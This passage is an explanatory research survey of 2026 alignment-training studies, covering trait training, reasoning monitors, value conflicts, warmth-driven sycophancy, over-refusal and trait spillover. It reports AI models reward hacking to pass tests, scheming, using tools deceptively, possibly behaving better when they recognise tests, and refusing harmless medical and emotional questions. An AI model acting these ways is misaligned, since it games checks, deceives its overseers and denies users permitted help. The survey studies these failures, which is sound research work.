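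In one example from the reward-hacking tests, a user wanted to improve a program that detects abusive comments and mentioned that its tests only required a high score. The baseline suggested making the program return a fixed score without training anything, while the trait-trained model suggested improving the program.

Trait training also made the model refuse more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Many of the evaluations include requests for things a model shouldn't do, so some of these refusals were appropriate. But refusals also rose from 0.7% to 8.5% on a set of medical questions, and from 7% to 40% on an evaluation of users' emotional reliance on the model.

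To find out whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that neither model refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11 points. However, seven of those 20 test the trained traits themselves. The average gain on the other 13 was about 6 points, and some measures of dishonesty hardly moved:

| Evaluation | Change on prompts that neither model refused (points) |
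|---|---|
| Reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | +21.8 |
| Deceptive use of tools | +7.2 |
| Deception in conversations with images | +1.1 |
| Scheming | +0.2 |
| Deception involving the model's written reasoning | −0.3 |

For the last three, refusals may account for most of any gain, so a higher deception score doesn't always come from more honest answers. That isn't necessarily a flaw, because declining can be the honest response to a task that invites deception, and this comparison leaves out those cases.

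Even the reward-hacking result depends on the measure. A separate set of tests examined whether a monitor, another model, could catch misbehavior by reading the model's reasoning. In these tests, both models misbehaved at about the same rate on impossible coding tasks (49.7% and 47.3%), but scheming fell from 68.0% to 39.4% and deceptive tool use fell from 91.3% to 67.8%. The monitor caught misbehavior at least as reliably as before, which is some evidence that the drops were not just the result of the trained model hiding misbehavior better.

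A model might also behave better only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use prompts based on real use of OpenAI's products, which are harder to recognize as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these 16, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The two groups measure different things, so recognition of tests is only one possible reason for the gap. The 3.6-point gain is probably the better guide to what the training would do in practice.

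The training did not damage the abilities that the researchers measured. Scores rose by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and by 7.1 on software engineering. Smaller or noisier gains in competition mathematics (4.8 points) and instruction following (1.2 points) were not significant. These results suggest that part of the improvement on factual and medical evaluations may come from the model becoming more capable.

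### The controls

The improvement came from what the researchers rewarded. Trait training significantly improved the model's results on seven of ten representative outside evaluations. Another copy, trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions, did not improve significantly on any of them.

Two further controls tested whether the gains came from overlap between the training and test topics. In the first, the researchers removed all health and science conversations from the trait data. The model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, about as much as the model trained on every domain did.

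In the second, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the tests were unrelated to health. This model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 points. Fourteen of the gains and one loss were significant. The table shows the four results that the paper highlights. Higher scores are better.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training | Significant? |
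|---|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | No (*p* = 0.27) |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 | Yes |
| Reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | Yes |
| Deception involving written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | Yes |

The first row is the closest counterpart to emergent misalignment, but it is also the only one of the four results that could easily be due to chance. The baseline already scored 0.840 there, which left less room for improvement than on the coding tasks.

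The health-only result is good evidence that better behavior can carry over from one subject to another. It is weaker evidence that good behavior spreads between traits, because the researchers restricted the subject of the training but not the kinds of good behavior it rewarded. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may measure tendencies, such as honesty, that also underlie the trained traits, and they regard this as part of their hypothesis.

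### Resistance to harmful prompts and fine-tuning

The researchers then instructed both models to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score on five health and mental-health evaluations fell by 0.251, and the trait-trained model's fell by 0.119. Instructing the models to act as a careful medical adviser raised both scores by about 0.09. The trait-trained model was therefore harder to push toward harmful behavior than the baseline, but about as responsive to helpful instructions.

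They also fine-tuned models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Evaluation | Model with no RL | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model still learned to give worse medical advice, but much less of the damage spread to other subjects. A serious weakness of this comparison, which Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, is that the other model had received no RL, so ordinary RL might have given the same protection. The test with harmful instructions used the proper baseline, so it is better evidence that the trait data made the difference.

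This resistance is useful only if the traits are good. The researchers warn that training could also entrench undesirable characters, which would make faults harder to remove later.

### Weak correlations between evaluations

If good behavior came from one underlying trait, models that did well on one alignment evaluation would usually do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. The average rank correlation between pairs of evaluations was 0.107, which is very weak but higher than chance would produce. Randomly shuffling the scores gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of trials.

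In a principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. Here it explained 28.2% of the variation. With so few models, even shuffled scores gave a first component that explained 15.3% to 20.8%, so the excess over chance is modest.

The two results fit together only if the correlations are uneven. If each of *k* evaluations had the same correlation ρ with every other, the first component would explain

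(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k* = (1 + 32 × 0.107) / 33 ≈ 13%

The actual figure is about twice that, so some evaluations must rise and fall together while others are unrelated or move in opposite directions. Some of this unevenness is noise, but some of it makes sense, such as the strong correlation between two evaluations of sycophancy. Two evaluations of reward hacking were not strongly correlated, so even tests with the same label may measure different things.

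General ability explains part of the pattern. When the researchers controlled for scores in science, mathematics and programming, the average correlation fell to 0.063, though the first component still explained 28.8% of the variation. They also predicted how the models would rank on each evaluation, using a component based on all the others. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.288, or 0.165 after controlling for ability. These predictions are too weak for a developer to rely on for any single evaluation.

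Training can produce broad gains despite such weak correlations, because correlations measure how scores vary together across existing models and are little help in predicting what happens when training changes one model. Suppose each score is the sum of a shared factor and a part specific to that evaluation, and the specific part has eight times the variance of the shared factor across existing models. Any two evaluations would then have a correlation of 1 / (1 + 8), or about 0.11, but training that raised the shared factor would still raise every score.

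The broad gains across 44 scores could come from fifteen separate improvements just as well as from one shared factor. The training rewarded fifteen traits, and some of them closely match what the outside evaluations measure. For example, reaching a goal without quietly breaking the rules is almost the definition of not reward hacking. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to train one trait at a time and test the rest, as Hunter and colleagues did with 24 traits. They found limited spillover, which suggests that the traits share some structure but aren't all controlled by one factor.

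### A less optimistic view from Anthropic

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic's interpretability team published on December 3, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change the model's behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment from experience in a document about research plans, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figures. But it comes from a team that investigates what goes wrong in some of the most capable models.

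Other work connected with Anthropic has found fixes that carry over well, so the disagreement isn't simply between two companies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten faults, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In *Teaching Claude Why*, some training data improved behavior well beyond the training situations, while other data improved little except the test score.

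Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as success. OpenAI's main result is an average improvement over a baseline, but a model can improve a lot and still behave badly. In one test, deceptive tool use after trait training was 23 points below the baseline but still occurred in 67.8% of cases. An investigator who looked at those cases could reasonably conclude that the training had generalized poorly. Investigators also focus on failures, such as those Lindsey mentions: hacking directed at real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. An average over 53 evaluations can rise even if rare behavior like this doesn't change.

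OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests also differ. The gains in OpenAI's study were smaller on prompts based on real use, which are closer to the situations where Anthropic's team finds problems. Some of the OpenAI study's tests also look for deception in a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so tests like these could miss more misbehavior in newer models.

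The training data could matter as much as the tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded good behavior in many realistic situations, with specific criteria for each, without first training the model on documents describing that behavior. Anthropic relies more on a written constitution and on examples that explain why Claude should act in certain ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* draws this contrast and notes that nobody has compared the two approaches directly. A comparison would need the same starting model and the same tests, including long tasks with real tools, since a method that works well in conversation may be much less effective on those tasks.

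## When improving one value weakens another

OpenAI's trait training improved the model's results on most of the outside evaluations, but it also made the model refuse more medical questions. A loss like this can occur because the two values conflict, so that no response satisfies both, or because the training data or method failed to teach the model to give a response that does.

Suppose an assistant manages a family's shared calendar, and the family has asked it to keep Nora's surprise party secret. Nora asks whether the family has plans for Saturday. Telling her about the party would break a confidence, and saying no would be a lie. If the assistant never discusses other people's plans, it can say so, which is honest and keeps the secret. A developer could avoid the conflict by training the model to give that reply. But if the assistant normally answers such questions, declining this one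 gives the party away. No reply is then both honest and discreet, and someone has to decide which matters more.

### Conflicting preferences as training data

Preference data can't distinguish these two situations, because each label only compares two responses. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls a pair of responses conflicting if two objectives rank them in opposite orders. Telling Nora ranks higher on honesty and saying no ranks higher on discretion, so the pair is conflicting whether or not a good third reply exists.

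Some earlier methods remove conflicting pairs from the training data. Vu and colleagues argue that the informative ones are worth keeping. Before collecting a label for one objective, they score how much it should change the model:

|*q* − *p*| × novelty

*q* is the probability that the model prefers the first response, and *p* is the estimated probability that the first response better meets the objective. Novelty measures how much the update from a new label would differ from the updates that earlier labels for the same objective produced. Suppose *q* is 0.8 for telling Nora, and *p* is 0.9 for honesty and 0.1 for discretion. The gap between *q* and *p* is 0.1 for honesty and 0.7 for discretion, so the discretion label is informative, while the honesty label mostly confirms what the model already does. After many near-identical questions about surprise parties, novelty falls towards zero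 and the same conflict becomes uninformative.

A model can't agree with both objectives on a conflicting pair, so one or both of the differences must be at least half the gap between the two values of *p*, which is 0.4 here. The method therefore picks many conflicting pairs without searching for them. They made up 29% to 80% of the pairs it chose, depending on the dataset and round.

When Vu and colleagues excluded these pairs and used the same labeling budget on others, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The drops were largest for two of the models on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and small on the other two datasets. The same reward models supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment shows that including these pairs improved agreement with those reward models, but not necessarily with people. An informative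 label also shows only which way one objective would move the model, not whether both objectives can be met.

A developer can show that a conflict between two values is avoidable by changing the data or method so that one improves without weakening the other. Failing to do so is weaker evidence that the conflict is unavoidable, because a better method may still exist.

### Warmth, errors and sycophancy

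Many companies train chatbots to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured what else this changes. They took 1,617 real conversations containing 3,667 chatbot responses and had GPT-4o rewrite each response to be warmer while keeping its facts. They trained five models on the rewritten responses with supervised fine-tuning (SFT): Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

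The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, or about 60% relative to each test's original error rate. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages and probably refers to the worst combinations of model and question.

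The gap between the original and warm models grew when the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings or a mistaken belief. In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

| What the question includes | Extra errors in the warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
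| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several statistical models, one of which estimates the gap for the question alone at 6.8 points, so differences of a point or less mean little.

The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about as well on MMLU and a mathematics test, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed the problem. Warm responses were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

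For their most useful control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o to be cold, using the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't by itself cause the warm models' additional errors.

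The first version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) had cold versions of only Qwen and Llama-3.1-70B. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 added a cold GPT-4o, and the main estimates barely changed. The GPT-4o comparison is the weakest of the three, because cold training made the model unstable and the researchers had to use a lower learning rate than for its warm version. For each of the two open models, the warm and cold versions had identical training settings.

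In a further test, the researchers instructed the models to be warm instead of training them to be. This also tended to increase errors, though the increase was smaller and less consistent.

The cold control shows that the style of the responses mattered, but warmth was only part of that style. The instructions for the warm rewrites asked for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, but never for friendly disagreement. Validating a feeling is close to validating the belief that comes with it. The models may have learned to link the two from the rewrites, or the rewrites may have brought out a link already present in human writing, where people often soften or avoid hard truths. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the second explanation, and also that human raters may have rewarded warmth over accuracy in earlier training.

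Warmth and honesty don't conflict on most of these questions. A model can comfort a sad user and still say that the Earth is round. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, but they leave open whether this would preserve both values.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. To test whether the cause was warmth itself or the way researchers had built the training data, they rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm replies that calmed the situation. The new data reduced the loss of safety, so at least part of that loss was avoidable. Their experiment covered harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the same data would prevent factual errors.

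### Anthropic's reports on its own models

Anthropic has described a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy in its Claude 4.5 models. Its researchers had newer models continue real conversations with older Claude models, some of which may have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users could find excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

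The researchers didn't select conversations in which the older model had gone wrong, so some conversations may have needed no correction. The three models also differ in size and much of their training. In separate automated audits, all three scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 was therefore much less sycophantic than Opus 4.1 without pushing back as strongly as Haiku, which suggests that developers can reduce the trade-off even if they can't eliminate it.

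A later result from Anthropic is consistent with this. After the company changed its training data on personal guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when users asked about relationships, and sycophancy also fell in other areas. Finding out whether the newer model was also less warm would require scoring both models for warmth on the same conversations.

### Answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones

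Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, a fault called over-refusal. One fix is to fine-tune the model on these harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues found in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) that this training can also make a model comply with harmful requests, even though none of the examples is harmful.

Their explanation is that both kinds of training replace refusal with compliance. Training on harmful answers does this for harmful requests, and training against over-refusal does it for harmless ones. A general drop in the tendency to refuse would fit both sets of examples, and would apply to all requests.

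One test of this varied how much the training had to change the model. The researchers made four sets of 100 harmless examples with the same answers but differently worded requests, which Llama-3.1-8B refused at different rates. They trained the model on each set and then gave it 520 harmful requests. A judge rated its responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

| Training requests refused beforehand | Harmfulness after training |
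|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original wording with the same answers gave a score of 1.00. The model lost more safety when the training had to reverse more refusals, though each result comes from a single training run.

The number of such examples also mattered. The researchers varied how many of 1,000 harmless examples were reworded to provoke refusals. When the reworded share rose from 10% to 100%, the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 11% to 94%. Most of that increase came after the reworded share passed 70%. The average harmfulness score reached only 2.47, so many of the responses that weren't refusals gave little harmful help.

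A large change in behavior was not enough on its own to weaken refusals of harmful requests. In one comparison, the model had refused 94% of the requests in one set and 91% in another before training. Requests in the first set shared a superficial feature, so the model could learn an exception just for them, and after training it failed to refuse only 5% of harmful requests. The figure was 69% for the second set, which had no such feature. Dubiński and colleagues similarly found that a model can tie a behavior to a cue in its training data, but here learning the narrow exception was safer than learning the broader behavior.

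Wang and colleagues also compared the changes in the model's weights with those from training on openly harmful examples. In the 5% of weights that differed most between training on the reworded requests and training on the original ones, the reworded requests produced changes more like those from two kinds of harmful training. Their cosine similarities were 0.13 and 0.23, compared with 0.04 and 0.20 for the original requests. The second difference is very small. This evidence fits the idea of a shared change but adds little to the behavioral tests.

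The two values are compatible here, since a model can answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. But the training data contained only requests the model should answer, so it had no examples of when to refuse. Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak training, in contrast, used only requests the model should refuse. Similarly, training a model only to resist unsupported pushback can make it worse at changing its answer when given good evidence, because it sees no examples where it should change.

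The natural remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training mixture. Adding unrelated examples works less well. When Wang and colleagues added up to 2,000 ordinary summaries or mathematics problems to 1,000 of their examples, the model still failed to refuse at least 79% of harmful requests in all but one mixture.

The researchers chose their requests to produce a strong effect, so ordinary training to reduce over-refusal may weaken safety less. Across three models and three tests, training on these requests led to harmfulness scores of 1.9 to 2.8, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for ordinary harmless data. The trained Llama model refused 3.5% of new harmless instructions, about the same as the 3.0% before training, so a check on everyday requests would not have revealed the loss of safety.

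### Preference training and reward models

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) studied such side effects earlier, in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using SFT followed by either RL or DPO, on a widely used Anthropic dataset in which people had compared responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. They tested five aspects of trustworthiness. The table gives average relative changes.

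| Aspect | Change after preference training |
|---|---|
| Recognizing morally wrong actions | Errors fell 31% |
| Toxic language | About the same |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Rose 150% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Fell 25% |
| Revealing private information | Rose 12% |

A tendency to say yes could explain both the best and the worst of these results. The ethics test described only wrong actions and asked whether each was against human morality, so a model that always said yes would get full marks. The stereotype test asked whether the model agreed with a biased statement, so the same model would get the worst possible score. Li and colleagues suggest sycophancy as the cause of the rise in stereotypes. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether the models had become better at moral judgment or just more likely to say yes.

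Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used the same dataset to study an earlier point in the process. A reward model is the scorer used in RL, and it learns from pairs of responses by reducing

−ln σ(score of the better response − score of the worse one)

where σ turns the difference into a probability. The researchers trained 54 small reward models from six base models, some on the helpfulness comparisons, some on the harmlessness comparisons and some on both. The table shows how often, in percent, each kind preferred the right response on some of the tests.

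| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests it should refuse (XSTest) | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| Harmless requests it should answer (XSTest) | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |
| Dangerous requests | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 |
| Ordinary chat, hard version | 15.9 | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| Answers that look helpful but miss the request | 74.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 |

The models trained on both objectives often did worse than the better of the two specialists. Tanwar and Atanasova treat this as interference, but the comparison is misleading because a model can score high on one row while failing the other. A model that nearly always prefers a refusal gets 98.7% on the first row and 5.8% on the second, an average of 52%. The helpfulness specialist averages 51% on the same two rows, and the jointly trained model averages 75%. Joint training gave the model some ability to tell harmful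 requests from harmless ones, which takes both kinds of data to learn.

The jointly trained models failed on dangerous requests, preferring the refusal only 41.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Across all the tests, joint training weakened harmlessness much more than helpfulness. It averaged about 50% on the helpfulness tests, against 51% for the helpfulness specialist, and 61% on the harmlessness tests, against 71% for the harmlessness specialist.

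Tanwar and Atanasova also report that the jointly trained models were correct in only 57% to 62% of the cases where at least one specialist was correct. This comparison adds little. The specialists usually made opposite choices on requests that a model could either answer or refuse, so one of them was almost always right, often without real judgment.

To look for a cause, the researchers picked out the neurons with the highest average activity in each specialist. Switching off these neurons in the harmlessness specialist lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Switching off those in the helpfulness specialist lowered its accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by 5. Each set of neurons therefore improved performance on one objective and tended to reduce it on the other.

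About half of the neurons in the two sets combined belonged to both, compared with 30% for random sets with the same distribution across layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the jointly trained models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one set lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The shared group was about twice as large as either of the others, which may account for some of this difference but hardly all of it.

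The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the jointly trained model. They scored each test +1 if both copies moved performance in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The shared neurons averaged −0.50 on harmlessness tests and −0.04 on helpfulness tests, compared with +0.38 and +0.09 for random neurons.

The opposition is therefore clear only on the harmlessness tests, where most questions are about whether to refuse or answer. The shared neurons might control which of these the reward model favors. A good reward model needs such a control to favor refusing some requests and answering others, so shared neurons with opposing effects don't prove that the objectives are incompatible. Larger models might also separate the objectives more easily.

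### What the remedies preserve

Gradient projection treats the whole model as one list of parameters. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, instead measure conflict in each attention head before training. Their score multiplies two quantities:

conflict = ½ (1 − cos(g_safe, g_general)) × exp(*G* − *S*)

The first part is 0 when the gradients for safety and general ability point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. *G* and *S* are the head's percentile ranks, from 0 to 1, for how much switching it off changes general ability and safety, respectively. A head with a cosine of −0.6, a *G* of 0.9 and an *S* of 0.2 scores 0.8 × e^(0.9 − 0.2), or about 1.6. A head with a cosine of 0.2, a *G* of 0.3 and an *S* of 0.8 scores about 0.24, so it is a safer place to train.

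The researchers divided the heads into four equal groups by score and fine-tuned one group at a time on safety data. The table gives average scores in percent for two of their three models.

| Heads trained | Llama, general ability | Llama, safety | Qwen, general ability | Qwen, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 |
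| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 |

Training a random quarter of the heads preserved far more ability than training all of them, so much of the benefit came from training fewer heads. Choosing the low-conflict heads instead added about three points of general ability in each model. The largest losses were in mathematics, where the fully trained models often gave an answer without working through the steps.

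Across the four groups, higher scores also went with more ability lost per point of safety gained. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 depending on the model and measure, but each is based on only four data points. Cai and colleagues calculated the scores once, so the scores wouldn't reflect any conflict that moved to other heads during training.

This method preserves knowledge and reasoning. It wasn't designed to protect a second value, such as warmth or willingness to accept correction. A developer could replace the gradient for general ability with one for such a value, but would first need examples that measure that value.

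In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to protect one value while training another. They trained models with DPO for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. After the first stage, they broke down the change in each weight matrix into directions and ranked these by how much the weights had changed along each one. They treated the directions with the largest changes as important for harmlessness and restricted the next stage's updates to the remaining directions, which are at right angles to them.

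If the harmlessness score's gradient lies entirely in the protected directions, the new update doesn't change that score to first order, but can still change it through curvature. If the curvature outside those directions is at most λ in size, an update of length *s* can change the score by at most ½λ*s*², which is 0.2 when λ = 0.1 and *s* = 2.

The guarantee has two gaps. First, Lin and colleagues state their version as a limit on how much safety can rise, but a developer needs a limit on how much it can fall. Second, their proof applies when the protected directions are those in which the safety score curves most, but the method protects those in which earlier training moved the weights most, and these may be different directions.

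The experimental results are better than the theory. The table shows one set of results for a Llama-3 model, in percent.

| Training | Harmful requests resisted | Helpfulness win rate | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
| Ordinary DPO | 51.9 | 72.9 | 66.5 |
| OrthAlign | 91.3 | 68.8 | 67.7 |

OrthAlign preserved harmlessness far better but lost about four points of helpfulness. A separate experiment on the same two values showed that some conflict remained. Increasing the number of directions available to the new objective from 12 to 26 lowered harmlessness from 93.8% to 81.3%, while helpfulness changed little beyond 14 directions. The harmlessness test contains only harmful requests, so it can't measure whether the protected model refuses too many harmless ones.

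Conflict-averse preference training can update all of a model's parameters and chooses a compromise between the objectives' gradients. The original 2021 method searches near the average gradient for the step that most helps whichever objective would gain least. Vu and colleagues used a later version, CAGrad-Clip, to train on the labels they selected. This improved both helpfulness and harmlessness in Qwen3.5-9B.

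However, they used the same trainer with every method of choosing labels, and two of the other methods raised that model's harmlessness but lowered its helpfulness. Conflict-averse training was therefore not enough to protect both values. The outcome depended on the choice of labels, though this choice mattered much less on the datasets with four and five objectives. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average reward with four objectives was 80.0, compared with 79.7 for labels chosen at random.

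### Conflicts that no training method can remove

These remedies change which parameters training updates, how it updates them, or which examples it uses. None of them can produce a response that satisfies two values if no such response exists. Suppose that declining to answer Nora would give the party away, so the assistant must either tell her about it, with probability *p*, or deny it. Its honesty score is then *p* and its discretion score is 1 − *p*, so the two add up to 1 whatever the model's weights are.

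The gradients of these two scores are exactly opposite, so removing the part of one that conflicts with the other leaves zero, and the model doesn't change. With equal weights, the average gradient is also zero, and a conflict-averse method that stays close to the average doesn't change the model either. Training only low-conflict heads or unprotected directions might still change *p*, but any gain in discretion would be an equal loss of honesty. If the protection works perfectly, *p* stays where the first stage of training left it, so the order of training determines the result.

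A developer can sometimes avoid the conflict between two values by changing the situation. If the assistant declines every question about other people's plans, refusing to answer Nora reveals nothing, and training can make such refusals more likely. Otherwise, the developer has to decide which value takes priority and label the examples accordingly. Without an explicit decision, the outcome depends on incidental choices, such as how many examples of each value the training data contains.

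## Predicting side effects before training

Most ways to prevent interference require the developer to know in advance which trait is at risk. The developer therefore needs to forecast side effects, preferably before a full training run.

### Measuring spillover between 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues built their grid of 24 traits largely to test such forecasts. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, which had only initial training, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They induced each trait in up to four ways. Two change only the prompt, either by telling the model in a system prompt to show the trait or by including eight example responses that show it. The other two train the model, using either SFT on 50 example responses or GRPO with the judge's score for the trait as the reward.

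They define the spillover from trait A to trait B as

S(A → B) = (average converted score for B after inducing A − average before) / spread of B

The spillover calculation first converts each response's score to the logarithmic scale described earlier. The spread is the standard deviation of trait B's converted scores across the original model and every version altered by the same method. If the judge scores every response 50 for trait B before training and 80 afterwards, the converted score rises from 0 to ln(80.5 / 20.5), or about 1.37. With a spread of 1.5, the spillover is 1.37 / 1.5, or about 0.91.

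Spillover was typically about a quarter of the targeted change, and it tended to be larger when that change was larger (a rank correlation of 0.45). A developer who trains harder against a fault should therefore expect larger side effects. Some effects were far above average. For example, training models to state and defend their positions with more certainty lowered their agreeableness by 2.2, averaged across the three models. Training against sycophancy may also make models less agreeable, since it can teach them to stand firm against users.

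### How well each forecast worked

The researchers evaluated each forecast by comparing its ranking of all the trait pairs with the measured ranking. The table gives the rank correlations for SFT. The last column converts each correlation into the chance of correctly placing a pair in the upper or lower half of the spillover values, assuming a normal distribution.

| Forecast of SFT spillover | Rank correlation | Correct half |
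|---|---|---|
| The same SFT on the other two models | 0.71 | 76% |
| A system prompt for the trait, on the same model | 0.58 | 70% |
| Drift (the average effect of training other traits) | 0.58 | 70% |
| GRPO for the trait, on the same model | 0.42 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | 0.35 | 62% |
| SFT on data that targets no trait | 0.34 | 62% |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 | 61% |
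| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 | 58% |
| Symmetry (the effect of B on A) | 0.18 | 56% |

The best forecast came from training other models on the same data, which suggests that a developer could learn a lot by training a smaller model first. But two of the three models are versions of Qwen3.5-9B, so agreement with an unrelated model might be lower. All three were also trained on the same 50 responses per trait, and those responses inevitably show other traits too, so some of the agreement may come from the particular examples. This doesn't matter to a developer who plans to use the same data in the full run.

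System prompts predicted side effects well for a method that requires no training. They also predicted GRPO's spillover fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52. Examples in the prompt predicted SFT's spillover less reliably. The correlation was 0.67 for the base model but only 0.16 for the model already trained as an assistant, which is the kind developers usually want to repair.

Spillover was harder to predict across training methods than across models. Spillover from GRPO on other models predicted a model's own GRPO spillover with a correlation of 0.63, but spillover from GRPO and SFT on the same model had a correlation of only 0.42. A developer who plans to use RL would therefore do better to run any pilot with RL.

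Claude Opus 5.5 could read the definitions and test questions for every trait but none of the results. Hunter and colleagues tried ten sets of instructions. Some told Claude to assume a particular theory, such as the persona account or the idea that models mostly learn the style of their examples, and others let it use any approach. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and no assigned theory did clearly better than letting Claude choose its approach. This is only weak evidence against the theories, because Claude may have applied them badly.

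Claude made the forecast from human psychology by matching the traits to the nearest human ones and using what psychologists know about how those correlate. This forecast worked better for the pairs with the strongest correlations in people (0.41), but poorly for traits with no clear human counterpart, such as self-preservation.

When asked whether training them on one trait would raise, lower or not change another, the models predicted the direction correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for one of Claude's best forecasts.

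Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so chance affects both the forecasts and the results they are meant to predict. A single judge model also scored all the responses used in these comparisons. Repeated runs would show how close the best forecasts already are to the highest accuracy this noise allows.

### Drift towards the base model

The drift forecast doesn't depend on which trait the developer trained. For each trait, it predicts the average change that SFT caused when the same model was trained on each of the other traits. It still predicted side effects as well as system prompts did. Much of what looks like a link between two traits is therefore a general effect of fine-tuning.

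In Qwen3.5-9B, SFT on other traits raised claims of sentience by an average of 0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered care for the user by 0.99. Across all 24 traits, these shifts had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the differences between the base and assistant versions. Extreme scores have more room to move towards the middle, which could explain some of this correlation, but it was still 0.72 after the researchers controlled for starting scores. They suggest that fine-tuning on almost anything undoes some of the training that turned the base model into an assistant.

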